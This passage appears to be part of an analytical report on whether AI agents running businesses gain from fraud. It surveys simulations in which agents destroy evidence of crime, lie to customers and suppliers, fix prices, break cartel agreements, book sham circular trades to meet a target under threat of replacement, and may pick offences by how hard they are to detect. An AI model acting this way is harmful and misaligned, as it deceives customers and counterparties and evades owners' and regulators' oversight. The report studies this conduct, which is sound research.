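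But logs do not start an investigation, and the company normally controls them. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 16 models, acting as agents told to maximize a company's profit, had to decide what to do with evidence of fraud and violent crime. In most instances they suppressed it to protect the company. So there is evidence both that agents record their intentions and that many will destroy records, and it is debatable which effect would be larger in practice.

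Most of what executives lose after a fraud is the value of their shares and future pay. An AI agent has neither, so it can't be punished this way. Kolt (2026) argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Soltes suggests that the simplest answer may be to hold the manager who oversees the software responsible. The manager would then have to supervise it closely, and much of the saving from using AI would disappear.

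This is a smaller problem for fines on companies. The penalty in the bribery estimate falls on the firm, which would lose the same money whoever arranged the bribe. The ambulance cases are more worrying because only criminal charges stopped those companies, and such charges might stop working too if an owner could plausibly blame the software. Courts have not settled this question.

Companies that use the same model might commit the same fraud in the same way. Suppose 12 companies each pay a bribe that has the historical 6.4% chance of punishment, and finding one leads investigators to all the rest. Each company's chance of punishment then rises to 1 − 0.936¹², or 55%, which is above the 52.8% at which the average bribe stops being profitable. If investigators never connected the cases, the chance would stay at 6.4%, and a method that had escaped detection once could spread to every copy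 of the model. This argument is hypothetical, since there are no real cases of either kind.

Authorities and auditors can also use AI to search for fraud, which would raise the chance of exposure for both human-run and AI-run companies. Historical detection rates are a reasonable starting point for bribery, but they probably overstate how much false billing would come to light.

### AI agents running simulated businesses

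Experiments with AI agents can at least show what they do when misconduct is profitable. The best known is Vending-Bench, in which the testing company Andon Labs has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and deals with complaints. The second version averages the scores from five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. A run takes about 2,000 turns, compared with about 75 for a typical coding benchmark (AI Engineer (2026)). Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

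Soltes and Harper Jung, a doctoral student at Harvard, worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models in this kind of business. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day plus a charge for the text it processed. Nobody told the agents to break rules or forbade them to. They invented company policies to avoid giving refunds, and some fixed prices. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one found another undercutting it. Because processing text cost money, some agents stopped considering refund requests. The Harvard Gazette quotes Soltes as saying that the misconduct "was not an accident".

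In the standard version of Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, it earned $8,017.59 (the previous record was $5,478.16), partly by lying to a customer about a refund and deceiving suppliers about its purchase history. In the competitive version, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3 and directed competitors to expensive suppliers (Futurism). Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 joined fewer cartels and showed none of the earlier deception, but made less money.

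The next model, Claude Fable 5, broke the pattern in which honesty seemed to reduce profits. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only one of three models to initiate price fixing in five competitive runs, and it finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5, which never did. In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

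Fable 5 called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run under the label of market stabilization. It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model decides which offences to refuse by how easily they can be detected, not by how much harm they do. If so, such an agent would be better than the average human offender at choosing offences that go undetected, and the historical averages would understate its profits.

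In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed on a simulated San Francisco street. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed to the others that nobody sell below $2.15, then charged $2.14 once they agreed (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. It also broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3 (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026), invented supplier bids and ignored refunds (TechRepublic, *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, 2026).

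Comparing different models cannot show how much a model earned from dishonesty, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 5 might have won without breaking any agreements. It would be better to test the same model with different instructions.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), pricing agents instructed to maximize profit charged an average of $1.554 and had a profit gain of 0.202. Studies of this kind usually set 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. When also instructed to avoid collusion, the agents charged $1.474 and the gain was 0.000. Avoiding collusion therefore eliminated the extra profit, although the 0.202 gain varied a great deal between runs (± 0.160).

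### A sham trade and its price

The most informative experiment is *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), in which six AI agents run two farms, two coffee roasters and two retailers. Each starts with $7,000, and they trade with one another for 90 simulated days. When their only aim was to maximize net income, the agents committed no misconduct. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as a roaster, $15,925 on average, and GPT-6 Astra earned $14,369. That gap is well within the variation between three runs.

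Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days and told them they would be replaced if they missed it. GPT-6 Astra proposed a circular trade, in which the two companies sell each other the same goods at an absurd price so that both can record revenue. Each roaster sold the other 30 kg of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and booked $30,000. The table shows how many of three runs included such a trade for each model running the other roaster. The last column covers runs in which the simulation marked overpriced stock down to market value at the end.

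| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet refused because the trade had "no real economic substance". One honest counterparty was enough to stop this fraud, and can be enough to stop a cartel. This check would not stop a bribe, because the other party is an official who wants the money.

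The sham trades followed the pattern of human accounting fraud, in which the manager gains and the business may suffer. They let the agent meet the target that decided whether it kept its role, but brought in no outside money. In one run with a profit target, a roaster turned away real orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee on its books.

Sugiura and colleagues added one sentence to the agents' instructions, either warning that an external auditor would report any trade not made at a market price or saying that such trades were fraud and not permitted. With either sentence, the sham trades disappeared from all three runs.

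| Instructions to GPT-6 Astra | Runs with sham trades | Revenue | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue target | 3 of 3 | $34,514 | $187 |
| Same, with audit warning | 0 of 3 | $17,252 | −$2,065 |
| Same, with prohibition | 0 of 3 | $17,394 | −$3,896 |

The audit warning is evidence that threats of exposure can influence AI agents, though it concerns one model in three short runs. The honest agents missed the target and lost between $2,000 and $4,000, a large amount for a company that started with $7,000. They lost it by selling coffee below cost to chase revenue. An owner who wanted profit would not have set that target, so most of the loss came from a bad instruction rather than from honesty.

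### Deceptive marketing and sales

Training can have an effect similar to setting a target. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products. Another model simulated 20 customers, who each chose between two pitches, and the training reinforced the winning pitches. They report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

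The 6.3% sales gain and the 14.0% rise in deception come from different training methods. The first method raised deception by 5.7%, and the second raised sales by 5.9%. These gains measure customers' preferences between pitches, not sales in the usual sense. Customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the original's about 56% of the time instead of 50%.

Deception can explain very little of that gain. The share of deceptive pitches rose 14.0%, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about one extra pitch in 300. Even if each of those extra pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The Qwen model's share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales rose only 0.08 points. A seller with the same training that discarded every deceptive pitch would therefore have kept nearly all of the gain, unless the check for deception missed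 many subtler lies.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents turned to deception as they adapted while bidding against each other. Even those that labelled their own conduct as deceptive defended it as necessary to win.

### How far simulated profit stands for real profit

The simulations leave out most of what makes fraud expensive. No competition authority was looking for the vending cartels, and customers who were not refunded could not sue. In the bribery formula, X − B − pC, the chance of punishment p was zero, so the simulated profit from cheating is the most the same conduct would earn in a similar real market. The simulations also contain no public officials or government budgets, where cheating is most profitable for real companies.

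Some agents knew nobody would get hurt. Fable 5, for example, reasoned that it could skip a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model that behaves badly for this reason might be more honest in a real shop, and one that suspects a test might behave better than it would outside one. The results therefore can't give a rate of misconduct in real businesses.

Simulated customers can be fairly realistic. In El and Zou's study, human participants shown pairs of pitches chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same rate as the simulated customers. But the participants had nothing at stake when they chose between descriptions. Real buyers can return a product that does not match its description, and may not buy from the seller again.

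Accounting rules can also decide whether fraud is profitable, as they did in *CoffeeBench* once the simulation marked down overpriced stock. A simulation's designers partly set the return to cheating when they choose these rules.

There are few real trading results from AI-run businesses. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven physical vending machines run by AI agents, with total sales of a little over $14,000 (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). That is about $2,000 a machine before costs. In an earlier trial, a kiosk that Claude ran lost money, according to Futurism. Models have improved a great deal since then, but these sums are too small to show what an AI-run company would gain by cheating.

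An experiment could better estimate the forgone return by giving the same model the same business with and without a ban on fraud and comparing the profits. An inspector would catch offenders at a realistic rate of 6.4% and impose a penalty worth 5% of the company's value. A few runs would not be enough, because in 12 runs with one bribe each, there is a 45% chance that the inspector would never catch anyone.
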